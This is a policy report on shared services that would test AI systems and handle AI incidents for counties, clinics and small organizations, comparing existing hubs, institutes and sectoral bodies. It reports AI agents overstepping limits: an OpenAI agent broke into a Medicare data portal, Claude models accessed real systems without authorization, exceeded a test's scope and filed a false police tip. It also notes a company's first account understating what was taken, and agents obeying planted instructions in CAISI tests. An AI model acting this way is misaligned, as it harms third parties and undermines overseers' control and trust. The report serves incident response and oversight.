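Dangerous-capability tests should stay with developers and national institutes. These tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. They require rare expertise, secure facilities and often a version of the model without its usual safeguards. They also concern the model itself, so fifty counties that use the same model don't need fifty separate tests. Research on a model's internals should stay with developers and national institutes too, because it requires the model's numerical weights, which developers of closed models keep secret.

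Testing AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, will need both national and local organizations. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service, and Singapore AISI (2026) reports that an agent could complete a task and still mishandle sensitive data. National institutes are well placed to develop such tests, but a county whose agent updates benefit files would need someone local to adapt the test to those files and check who could read them afterwards.

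A local service can test the model only through the application, so it can often show that an answer is wrong but not why. Even careful testing could miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. But the service can compare results from several counties' systems, which neither a single county nor the developer's laboratory can do. If chatbots from different vendors in six counties give the same wrong answer, and the leaflets in all six are correct, the cause probably lies in the model they share, and the service can send the developer six sets of prompts that reproduce the error.

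## How a shared service would handle AI incidents

Careful testing reduces failures but does not end them. When a county's chatbot turns away a family entitled to food aid, the benefits office needs to call someone who has dealt with such a case before. An extension service's incident desk takes these calls. Its staff help the client limit the damage, find out what went wrong, and warn other clients whose systems may have the same fault.

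In this invented example, forty small clinics use the same tool to turn doctors' notes into instruction sheets for patients. One vendor built the tool on a large developer's model. A nurse at one clinic notices that a sheet tells an arthritis patient to take methotrexate once a day, when the doctor's note says once a week. Taking it daily by mistake can be fatal. The nurse corrects the sheet before the patient leaves, so this incident is a near miss.

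### From the nurse's call to a new test

The desk first has to receive the report. It should make reporting easy, because the nurse has already solved the clinic's own problem and gains little by calling. The desk needs the doctor's note, the exact sheet, the time, the name of the tool, and whether any patient has acted on a wrong instruction. It should not expect the nurse to know whether the model, the vendor or the clinic caused the error.

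Suppose the forty clinics produce 20,000 sheets a month, 100 of them mention a drug taken weekly, and the tool gets 5% of those 100 wrong. That makes five dangerous sheets a month, or one every eight months at an average clinic, where staff would reasonably take it for an isolated mistake. If staff catch four out of five and report all of those, the desk receives four reports a month and can see a pattern that no single clinic could. If they report only a tenth of what they catch, the first report arrives after two and a half months on average, and in that time two or three patients take home a wrong sheet.

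Next, the desk *judges severity*. It should rank incidents by how bad the worst plausible outcome is, how many people are exposed, and how likely someone is to notice in time. Five errors in 20,000 sheets is a rate of 0.025%, which would look excellent in a test report and would put this incident near the bottom of a ranking by frequency. On the desk's criteria, a single unconfirmed report about methotrexate deserves attention the same day, while a report of wrong parking directions can wait.

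*Containment* should begin before anyone knows the cause. The desk could ask all forty clinics to write the sheets for weekly drugs by hand. At five minutes each, the group's 100 sheets a month would take a little over eight hours, which is little work to lose if the report turns out to be mistaken. The clinics must also find the patients who already have a wrong sheet at home, whereas containing a software breach mostly means shutting the intruder out. If the vendor switched models three months ago, staff have about 300 old sheets to check.

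Meanwhile the clinic and the vendor should *preserve the logs*: the note, the sheet, the tool's standing instructions, its settings and the model version. Vendors often delete such records on a schedule. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why old records matter. The company, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of test runs for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and found three. The search missed a set of records that staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had deleted them after six months, it would probably never have known about that incident.

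Clinical logs contain patients' details, so they should stay at the clinic where possible. Each client should sign a privacy agreement with the desk when it joins, so that it doesn't have to wait for lawyers during an incident.

The desk then tries to *reproduce the fault*, which is often harder than with ordinary software. If the error appears at random in 5% of attempts, a nurse who enters the same note three more times has an 86% chance of getting three correct sheets. The desk would need about 60 automated attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again. Faults in AI agents can also be intermittent. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, an investigator who repeated the test five times would have about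 a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Once the desk can reproduce the error, it can change one part of the system at a time. If the error disappears when the desk removes the vendor's template, the template is the likely cause. It may, for example, put every drug under a heading for daily medicines. If the error persists with other templates and in another vendor's product, the model is the more likely cause.

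The desk contacts the vendor at once, and the developer too if the evidence points to the model. The supplier of ordinary software can usually fix a security flaw by rewriting the faulty code and sending customers a patch, but a language model has no line of code that turns "weekly" into "daily". The developer can retrain the model, but this takes time and may cause new errors elsewhere. The vendor may have a better option that makes patients safer without changing the model, such as a simple program that compares the dose on the sheet with the dose in the note and blocks any mismatch.

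*Warning the other clients* should not wait for any of this. The desk should name the tool and the drugs, tell clients what to do that day, and leave out the name of the clinic that reported the problem. It has to be more careful when attackers could exploit a fault, because the details could help them before the vendor has a defence. In this case nobody is attacking the clinics, so secrecy would only prolong the danger. The desk should still limit how many warnings it sends, because clinics that receive one every day will stop reading them.

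The legal duty to notify the authorities generally stays with the clinic or the vendor, but the desk can tell them which duties apply. In the United States, medical providers must report breaches of patient privacy to the federal health department, but this error disclosed no patient information. The Food and Drug Administration takes reports about medical devices, and whether a tool that rewrites instructions counts as a device depends on exactly what it does. A specialist has to answer that question, but one specialist can answer it for all forty clinics.

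Finally, the desk *turns the case into a new test*. Its staff write 60 or more invented notes that include drugs taken weekly, fortnightly or monthly, run them through the tool as each clinic has set it up, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Clinics that join the following year also benefit from the test that the nurse's call prompted.

### Two agencies that learned late

The desk in this example starts work because a nurse noticed something. In two cases from 2026, the affected public body did not notice the incident and learned of it from the AI company nearly three months later.

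In June an experimental OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it could not find the figure, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data without OpenAI's authorization. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's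 AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

| Stage of the Medicare case | Time taken | Could a shared desk have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | No |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | Possibly |
| Email to first reading | 1.5 days | Yes |
| First reading to senior officials | About 8 days | Yes |

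A desk with a staffed phone line and a list of whom to call could have saved most of the last nine or ten days. It might also have saved part of the 29 days before that, if OpenAI was slow partly because it did not know whom to tell, but it would not have shortened any delay caused by legal or commercial concerns. Nor could it have shortened the time before OpenAI knew of the breach, which was well over half of the 92 days. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock and still learned of the breach from an email, and a small council would probably do no better.

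The desk's clearest advantage would have been connecting the cases. OpenAI's models had also accessed three other Australian public bodies' sites without permission, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The institute heard two weeks after Services Australia, although the agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute before turning to the Medicare portal. A desk serving all four could have asked OpenAI on the first day which other Australian sites its models had visited, and told every agency to keep its logs.

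A shared service would also have had to treat OpenAI's first account as provisional. The company said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's later statement, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that had relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords. According to both accounts, the model did not access individual patients' records.

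Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reviewed both the government's response and OpenAI's. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures were designed for malicious cyber activity and did not suit a novel incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early. The email had described a "security vulnerability", so the technical staff checked that it was real and began to fix it, as they would for any vulnerability. They were right to, but fixing one portal does not stop the agent from trying another. Staff at an AI incident desk would have had a reason to ask about the agent as well as the portal.

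The Philadelphia case was much less serious. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a police site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after the submission. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

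A shared desk would have made almost no difference to this one tip, since the spam filter had already contained it, but the desk could have done more for other agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour, some of it on federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic notified each agency involved and judged the real-world impact minimal. It left out the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is sensible, but it leaves another city's police with little idea of what to look for in their own records. A desk that promised confidentiality, as aviation's reporting schemes do, could pass on such details privately.

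Neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police had deployed the AI that affected them, so testing every AI system they owned would not have prevented either incident. A desk that served only organizations with their own AI systems would have missed both incidents. The shared service's desk should therefore accept calls from any public body or small organization in its area, including those that use no AI.

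Faster discovery and disclosure depend on the developers, and probably on law. PM&C recommends the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines. Australia accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no reporting duty and set no start date. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and has promised a taskforce of outside experts to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. A reporting law would also need somewhere for the reports to go. If Australia had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of finding the breach, and OpenAI had met the deadline by emailing the same inbox, senior officials might still have waited nine days.

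### What cybersecurity has already tried

Computer administrators also had no common contact for exchanging information when the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread through the early internet in November 1988. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone can report a flaw without being a member, and the centre's staff find the companies whose products are affected, pass on the evidence and help them agree on a publication date. By default, the centre publishes 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists.

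The 45-day deadline gives vendors a reason to act, and an AI desk without enforcement powers could also set one. It would have to adapt the rule, because 45 days is far too long to withhold a warning about methotrexate and may be too short for a developer to retrain a model. The desk could warn clients immediately about what to avoid, and set the deadline for publishing the vendor's response.

The centre counted six incidents in 1988, 132 in 1989 and 137,529 in 2003, then stopped publishing the figure because automated attacks had become so common that the count meant little. An AI desk could run into this problem sooner, since one faulty model can produce thousands of wrong answers in a day. It should count faults and the people they affect rather than each wrong answer.

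CERT/CC deals mainly with flaws in products, whereas an *information sharing and analysis center*, or ISAC, serves the organizations in one sector. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged American industries to set up ISACs, and financial firms opened theirs the following year. Members typically pay dues in return for alerts, analysis, and a way to tell competitors about an attack without revealing who suffered it. The weakness is that a member can read everyone else's warnings and contribute none, and the nurse's clinic could do the same with a shared service for AI incidents.

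The closest precedent for an AI incident desk is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which has served American state, local, tribal and territorial governments since 2003 and is run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. For most of its history, the federal government paid for much of the work, and membership was free. A town with no security staff could get alerts, call an operations centre at any hour, have connections from its computers to known malicious sites blocked, and ask specialists to help investigate an attack. A county would want the same services after an AI incident, but would also need people who understand AI.

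The MS-ISAC had about 18,000 member organizations by 2025. The United States has roughly 90,000 state and local governments, so the free service had reached at most a fifth of them in two decades, and probably fewer, because some members were separate departments, schools or utilities. Membership is a weak measure of use, since an organization can join and never open an alert. The Center for Internet Security's own figures include more than 25 billion blocked connections to harmful sites in 2024, but one infected machine can attempt thousands of connections, and many blocked attempts would have done no damage. These numbers establish that governments used the service, but they don't measure how many attacks it prevented.

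Federal support for the MS-ISAC ended in 2025. In March its funder, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cut about $10 million from the Center for Internet Security's work, including all funding for a sister organization that served election offices. The Center used its own money to keep many of the MS-ISAC's services going. CISA let the remaining agreement expire on 30 September, saying it would support state and local governments directly with grants, free tools and advice. The MS-ISAC began to charge for membership.

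Dues kept the organization running, but they harm an incident desk more than they harm most services, because every member that leaves also stops reporting. If half of the forty clinics dropped out rather than pay, those that stayed would wait an average of five months for the first methotrexate report instead of two and a half. The poorest clinics are the most likely to leave, and they also have the fewest staff to catch errors on their own.

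### The AI-specific bodies

Several organizations now collect reports of AI failures, but they were not built to help a clinic or a county. Carnegie Mellon set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023 to extend CERT/CC's methods to AI. It would be a good partner for a shared desk when somebody finds a way to attack a widely used model, because it can draw on CERT/CC's experience with handling many vendors at once. But it focuses on security, and the methotrexate error involves no attacker or break-in.

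The same limit applies to the AI-ISAC that the White House proposed in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security would lead a centre that shares information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, including healthcare and government. The plan sets no budget or deadline for the centre. As described, an AI-ISAC could warn hospitals about a new way to steal data through chatbots, but it would have no clear reason to warn them that a tool confuses weekly and daily doses. Errors of that kind may be the more common problem for small organizations.

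Public databases cover a broader range of harms. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone and covers events from car crashes to wrongful arrests. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Both are useful for research, and a shared desk could search them for earlier failures when listing harms to test. But they depend heavily on journalists, who learned of the Medicare breach and the false tip months later. Journalists will almost never report an error that is caught in time, such as a sheet that a nurse corrects before the patient leaves.

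In 2024, the nonprofit research organization MITRE began a scheme for organizations to share anonymized reports of AI incidents, to try to reach unpublished cases. This suits a company with a security team that knows what to submit. The nurse needs someone to answer the phone, contact the vendor and call the other thirty-nine clinics. That person could then file the report with MITRE on the clinic's behalf.

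## Public and sectoral bodies that already do part of the work

A government could create a new agency to employ extension staff, but adding testing and incident work to an existing organization might be cheaper and faster. Several organizations already advise small firms, test AI models or help hospitals choose software. A clinic or county would want to know whether such an organization would serve it, what help it offers and at what price, who chooses the tests, and who sees the results.

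### AI-Ready America

The largest American candidate is AI-Ready America, a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic research. In its March call for proposals, *TechAccess* (2026), NSF plans up to 56 "coordination hubs", one for each state and territory and the District of Columbia. Each hub would receive $1 million a year for three years, and possibly for a fourth while it closes down or finds other money. All 56 would cost $168 million over three years, or $224 million if they all got a fourth year.

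NSF plans to choose ten hubs in the first round, twenty in the second and the rest in the third. First-round proposals were due on 16 July 2026, and letters of intent for the second round are due on 15 December. NSF also invited proposals, due on 21 July, from organizations wanting to be the programme's national lead. The lead would receive up to $5 million a year for up to five years to help the hubs learn from one another. Separate competitions, which NSF expects to be worth $5 million to $10 million each, would pay for trials of new approaches.

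A hub would keep a public inventory of its state's AI training and services, write a strategic plan, coordinate training, and bring together employers and educators in important industries. Its fifth duty, which most resembles extension, is to give local governments, small businesses and others "hands-on assistance" with AI, including advice, technical setup, customization and deployment. NSF wants hubs to do this through existing local organizations wherever possible, and it names Cooperative Extension, Small Business Development Centers, job centers and business centers for veterans. The part of the Agriculture Department that oversees federal extension funding is a partner in the programme. A hub may also keep a roster of credentialed practitioners, which NSF calls an AI Deployment Corps.

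This arrangement resembles Smith-Lever's three tiers, with the national lead setting direction, the hubs coordinating each state, and local agents visiting clients. The main Smith-Lever grants vary with population and usually require matching money, but the AI hubs' grants would all be the same size, and applicants may not pledge matching money. Each hub would get $1 million a year, or about $1.70 per resident in Wyoming and 3 cents per resident in Texas. The 56 hubs would cost $56 million a year in total, about a sixth of the main Smith-Lever grants in 2024.

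A hub with that budget could not test many systems. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year with travel and overheads (an invented figure), the whole grant would pay for five. At two weeks of one person's time per system, those five would need more than two years to test one system for each of Texas's 254 counties, with no time left for clinics, schools or small firms. The hub would have to find other money, which NSF asks applicants to plan for, or leave most of the work to its local partners.

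Those partners know their clients, but NSF does not ask them to test anything. NSF's performance metrics for the hubs include the numbers of people trained, small businesses and government bodies assisted, and statewide meetings held, as well as the hours or dollars saved through AI adoption. The same metrics are used to measure the success of the whole initiative. None of them covers tests run, failures found or incidents handled.

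Suppose a hub helps two counties set up benefits chatbots. The first launches immediately and saves 1,000 hours of telephone work in a year. The second tests its chatbot, finds that it misstates the income limit for large families, and delays the launch by three months to fix it. The hub can count both counties as assisted, but the first looks better on hours saved, even if its chatbot makes the same error. A hub director who must show results within three years has an incentive to prefer clients like the first county. It is not yet known whether directors will act on this incentive, and a good one may insist on testing anyway.

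NSF's rules would allow better measures. The listed metrics are a minimum, and applicants may propose additional duties for their hub. A state applying in the second round could offer to test its clients' systems and report how many serious failures it found, how many the clients fixed, and how many reappeared on retesting. NSF could also devote one of its competitions to shared testing. Either change would cost far less than creating a new agency and would not require an act of Congress.

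### Europe's hubs and test facilities

The European Union has run a similar network since 2023. More than 200 European Digital Innovation Hubs serve small and medium-sized firms and public bodies, each in its own region. The EU typically pays half the costs of the hubs it funds, and national and regional governments pay most of the rest, so clients get much of the help free or at a discount. The hubs provide training, introduce firms to investors and partners, and offer "test before invest" services, which let a firm try out a technology with the hub's experts and equipment before spending its own money.

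A chain of bakeries might use this service to check a program that forecasts daily bread sales. The hub could run the program on last year's figures and compare its forecasts with what the shops sold. Such an evaluation on the client's own data is more than NSF requires of its hubs. Average accuracy may be enough to tell the chain whether the program is worth buying, but it would not be enough to judge the clinics' instruction-sheet tool, whose dangerous errors were too rare to affect an average. To test for safety, a hub would have to search for rare and serious errors.

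The hubs measure their clients' progress with a questionnaire on digital maturity, which covers topics such as strategy, staff skills, data management and automation. Clients complete it at the start and again later, and the European Commission can compare scores across regions. This is better than counting visits because it measures whether clients change. But the questionnaire covers how a firm uses technology, not how often the technology fails, so a firm can raise its score by installing a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers. In October 2025 the Commission announced that it would turn the hubs into "Experience Centres for AI" to speed up adoption, which makes the lack of a failure measure more important.

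A second European programme, the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, mainly provides testing. The EU and its member states launched four of these facilities in 2023, for farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities, with a combined budget of about €220 million over five years. For example, the maker of a weeding robot can try it in real fields, and the developer of a diagnostic program can try it in a hospital setting. The facilities offer reduced prices to smaller companies.

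Their usual client is the company that sells the product, not the organization that will use it. A city can host a trial of a company's traffic software without deciding what the trial measures. Such trials are still useful to small deployers, because vendors can fix the faults they find before small deployers buy the product. But a company that pays for a trial normally decides which product to submit and how much of the outcome to publish, so the buyer may see only a line in a brochure. A clinic that buys a diagnostic program a year after its trial, in a newer version and for different patients, still needs its own test. The regulatory sandboxes under the EU's AI Act, where companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision, are also mainly for providers of AI systems.

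### National institutes and state research centers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute have testing skills that few hubs could match. Both test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and they work mainly for their own governments and with the large developers that give them access to models. Neither offers to test a county's chatbot, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. If just 1% of American state and local governments asked CAISI for a test each year, it would receive about 900 requests, not counting any from clinics or small firms.

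Ordinary deployers can still use what the institutes publish, such as Britain's free Inspect software. CAISI also sometimes publishes results that help a buyer choose between models. In September 2025 it reported on how often AI agents follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Agents built on the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. That is relevant to a county that wants an agent to read residents' emails, since anyone can put an instruction in an email. But all those models are now old, and the comparison doesn't cover whether the county's vendor has added a filter that blocks such instructions, or whether the agent can reach records it doesn't need.

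New York has set up a state-level centre with some of the same aims. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2026, with a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg. The State University of New York added $25 million in research capital, according to its *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Hochul launched the centre on 10 November as the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, headquartered at Binghamton University. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that more than 80 scientists will take part while staying at their own institutions around the state. They will have access to Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project.

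The center will test the safety and security of the most advanced models independently of their developers. It will also train AI safety experts and study how AI can help scientific discovery (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). It will develop measurements and standards, provide evidence for policymakers, and work with the state's digital governance office at the state's request. That office is preparing to register large developers under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. From January 2027, the act will require these companies to publish safety frameworks. Covered developers will also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

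The center's direct users will therefore be state officials and researchers. Its announced duties don't include any service that a county, clinic or school could apply for. The January plans were a little broader, since Hochul spoke of confidence in AI "particularly in public sector applications" and SUNY promised to turn findings into "real-world practices". But Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* presents the center as a research hub for the SUNY system. In SUNY's announcement, the executive of Broome County, where Binghamton is located, welcomed the research, talent and opportunities the center would bring, but did not mention help with the county's own software.

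Hochul justified the center by saying, "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." A county has the same reason to doubt its vendor, though its stakes are lower and its budget is much smaller. Nobody has yet given the center the job of supporting local staff, but it could do so without taking on any clients by publishing tests for them to adapt, such as a method for checking whether a chatbot treats English and Spanish speakers alike. University specialists give county agents roughly this kind of support in farming.

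In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended a publicly owned computing resource, CalCompute, which would let independent researchers test advanced AI systems. The agency suggested funding it with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organizations. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state left the initiative out of its budget in May. A group already working with the agency then formed a research consortium, which is due to report by 1 January on who has computing capacity and who needs it, including nonprofits and community organizations. NSF also has a set of AI infrastructure hubs, separate from AI-Ready America, that will give researchers, students and educators more access to computing.

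A laboratory that studies a large model's internals needs a lot of computing power, but a small deployer can send a few thousand questions to a chatbot with only an ordinary laptop and a connection to the vendor's service. More computers would not make up for the county's lack of people who can write the questions and judge the answers.

### Singapore's matchmaking and the case for vouchers

Singapore's assurance sandbox tests the systems that organizations use, which few of the other programmes do. Private firms do the testing and agree its scope with each deployer, so the sandbox does not need a large public staff. Other deployers can copy the methods from its case studies. Singapore's older AI Verify toolkit, released in 2022, lets a company test its own predictive models against governance principles. The toolkit has no pass mark, and the government has warned that the toolkit cannot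 guarantee that a system is safe.

The published results are useful but hard to generalize from. The deployers in the 2025 pilot all volunteered, and organizations with embarrassing results have less reason to agree to a case study. A clinic with only one IT specialist could not spare as much staff time as KBTG did, even if the testing firm charged nothing.

A government could extend the Singapore model to poorer clients with vouchers that pay part of a private tester's fee. In the earlier example, a $5,000 voucher would make the $12,000 test worth buying for the county. Vouchers have some advantages over a public service. A government can start them quickly, without hiring testers on public salaries. A client can choose a firm that knows its industry or speaks its residents' languages. And if demand is low, the government will have spent little.

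But vouchers could lose much of the saving from shared tests. The $12,000 estimate assumed that fifty counties shared one set of tests, which cost $100,000 to build. If five competing firms each build their own set, the cost rises to $20,000 a county. Competition might offset some of this by reducing the firms' costs, and two sets of tests might find faults that one would miss. A government could recover most of the saving by requiring firms that accept vouchers to publish their reusable tests, though firms would probably charge more for work they had to give away.

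A voucher also would not help the county recognize a careful tester. The government would need a list of approved firms and some way to check their work, perhaps by having a second firm repeat a sample of the tests. Britain has begun to subsidize the testing industry rather than its customers, with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, announced in 2025, that pays for the development of new testing methods. That could eventually make private tests cheaper or better, but it does not give a small charity the money to buy one.

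### Sectoral bodies

A *sectoral body* is a shared organization that serves one industry or type of institution. In American healthcare, the Health AI Partnership does some of the work that a large health system's central office would do for its hospitals. Duke University's health innovation institute leads it with other health systems, and charitable foundations have paid for much of its work. Researchers interviewed health system staff about how they adopt AI and used the answers to write free guidance on eight steps, from choosing a problem to updating or retiring the tool. One step is to gather evidence that the tool is safe and works locally.

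In addition to written guidance, the partnership's Practice Network offers experts who help organizations with few resources, such as community health centers, work through these decisions for tools they are considering. This is extension in almost every respect, including the personal contact. The network reaches only a few organizations at a time, and it mainly publishes guides and accounts of how health systems made their decisions. It does not appear to have published how many tools its clients tested, how many they changed or rejected, or whether patients were better off.

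A sectoral body can pool results from similar organizations that use the same model, a statistical advantage that a general hub lacks. Hospitals usually check a predictive model locally with a silent trial, running it on their own patients for several months without showing doctors the scores, then comparing the scores with what happened. Suppose a small hospital has 40 sepsis cases during the trial and the model flags 30 of them in advance. The measured detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the model is mediocre or good. If ten similar hospitals pool their results and get the same 75% on 400 cases, the interval narrows to about 71% to 79%.

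Pooling works only if the hospitals are alike enough, because an average can hide one hospital where the model fails badly. The body should therefore report each hospital's result next to the pooled one, and investigate any hospital that differs by more than chance would explain. Patient records can stay at the hospitals, which need to send only counts of cases flagged and missed. Most of the work would be writing the program that produces these counts. Much of that program could be reused, since many hospitals buy their records software from the same few suppliers, but somebody would have to check it at each hospital because hospitals often record diagnoses and treatments differently.

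This suggests that a sectoral body is best placed to run tests of accuracy. Independent hospitals have the most to gain, since they test their models locally much less often than hospitals in systems do. But advice from an outside body may not close the whole gap, because a hospital system's central team has authority that the partnership lacks. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group with a much larger membership, also works on shared standards for testing.

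American local governments also have a sectoral body, the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José, California, started in 2023. Hundreds of public agencies have joined. They share policies, contract clauses and a fact sheet on which a vendor must describe how it trained its system and how well the system performs. A small town can send the sheet to a vendor right away for free, and it learns something even if the vendor refuses to fill it in. But the town must take the answers on trust or find somebody to check them.

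### The forms compared

The table compares these programmes on the points a prospective client would ask about. The American hubs appear as NSF has planned them.

| Form and example | Clients | Service | Price to the client | Who chooses the tests | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional hub: AI-Ready America | Small firms, local governments, other organizations | Advice, training, setup | Not set by NSF | Testing not required | People trained, organizations assisted, savings |
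| Regional hub: EU innovation hubs | Smaller firms, public bodies | Training, trials before purchase | Free or discounted | Client and hub staff | Activity and digital maturity |
| EU testing facilities | Mainly companies that develop AI products | Trials in realistic settings | Discounted for smaller companies | Mainly the company | Services offered, selected cases |
| National institute: CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | Governments, large developers | Tests of advanced models | No service for small deployers | The institute | Selected results, free software |
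| Research centre: New York | State officials, researchers | Model tests, standards, evidence for policy | No service for small deployers | The center's scientists | Tools and standards, as planned |
| Sectoral body: Health AI Partnership | Hospitals and clinics | Guidance, help with adoption | Guides are free | The hospital, with advice | Guides and case studies |
| University clinic: Cornell Tech | Public service organizations | Red-teaming by students | Free | Students and client | No results so far |
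| Private testers: Singapore's sandbox, or a voucher | Organizations that use generative AI | Tests of the client's own application | The tester's fee, less any subsidy | Client and tester | Case studies |

The bodies with the most technical skill mostly work for governments and AI companies, while those that reach the most small organizations mostly promote AI adoption. Incentives probably explain this split. Testing a frontier model requires scarce experts, who are more useful examining a model that millions of people use than one county's chatbot. And a politician who funds a programme for small businesses can more easily point to firms that adopted AI and grew than to errors that never happened.

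These organizations should share the work. A regional hub is a sensible first contact because its partners already know local clients such as bakeries and county clerks. A sectoral body could provide shared tests for clients that use similar systems, as hospitals do, and a university could provide them for other clients. Private testers could take the cases that need unusual languages or skills. Someone would have to coordinate these organizations, because a county that negotiated with each of them separately would spend more time on meetings than it now spends on testing.

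### What no existing body does for small deployers

A county can get a lot of free help before it buys a chatbot. It can send the GovAI fact sheet to vendors, look up published tests of the underlying model, and perhaps ask an NSF hub for advice. Help is much harder to find once the county has a specific system to evaluate.

Some organizations will test a client's own application, but they don't offer this to small deployers in general. The Cornell clinic tests for free, but only as much as its students can handle. Singapore's sandbox arranges tests by private firms for organizations that can supply staff and, if there is no subsidy, pay. None of the programmes in the table promises a test to every eligible county or clinic that asks, and none keeps a public waiting list that would show how many want one.

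None of these bodies stays after a test to see that the problems are fixed. The Cornell students' work ends with recommendations to the client. Staff at an AI-Ready America hub might be able to change a chatbot's settings, since their duties include technical setup, but someone else would have to test it first to show them what to change. Nor does any public programme here offer to rerun a small client's questions each month and telephone if the answers have changed.

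The largest gap is in incident handling. Neither the MS-ISAC nor the AI incident databases would take the nurse's call, press the vendor for a fix and warn the other clinics the same day, and none of the programmes in the table offers to do so. Under the New York law, developers will report critical incidents to the state. The nurse's report would come from a deployer and concern an ordinary product, so it would probably fall outside that system.

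Nobody collects test results from many small deployers either. A hub may know fifty counties, and a national institute may have direct contact with the developer, but no organization compiles the counties' failures and reports them to the developer, which can retrain the model. Without such a collection, nobody can tell how often small organizations' AI systems fail, or whether the failures are becoming more or less common.

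New York may be able to fill these gaps more easily than any other state. The Binghamton center's scientists could design tests, Cornell Tech's students could run them, and Cornell University's Cooperative Extension, which has staff in counties throughout the state, could find the clients. One of the center's two interim directors, Greg Morrisett, is also the dean of Cornell Tech. However, the center's announced duties do not include working with the clinic or the county agents, and the state would still have to staff an incident line during student holidays.

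## Which organizations use free expert help, and which act on it

A free test helps nobody if the county that needs it never hears of the offer, declines it, or files the report and changes nothing. How much good an extension service does depends on every link in a chain:

organizations improved = eligible × share contacted × share accepting × share acting

Suppose 1,000 councils, clinics, schools and small firms in one state use AI systems that should be tested. The service contacts 30% of them, and 20% of those accept. *Uptake*, the share of eligible organizations that use the service, is then 6%. If half of the organizations tested fix what the testers found, the service improves 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 30 organizations, or 3% of those eligible, although none of the three shares looks very low by itself.

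Raising the contact rate by ten percentage points would increase the total from 30 to 40. Raising acceptance by the same amount would increase it to 45, and raising action would increase it to 36. Raising acceptance gives the largest gain, but the service would have to test 90 systems instead of 60. If it only has staff for 60, more applicants mean a longer waiting list, and the service can help more organizations improve only by getting more of its clients to act.

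Some of the 30 organizations might have found and fixed their problems anyway. *Additionality* is the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the service. If 10 of the 30 would have acted on their own, the other 20 fixes are due to the service.

No AI testing programme appears to have published figures for the whole chain. Older services have measured parts of it.

| Evidence | Links it informs |
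|---|---|
| Farm advice passed on by other farmers, Mozambique and Malawi | Contact, action |
| Farm advice by text message, mainly East Africa | Action |
| Energy audits of US factories | Action |
| Health IT centers for US doctors | Contact and acceptance together, action |
| Management consulting in Colombia | Acceptance, action |
| US government cybersecurity scanning | Acceptance, action |

### How farm advice travels

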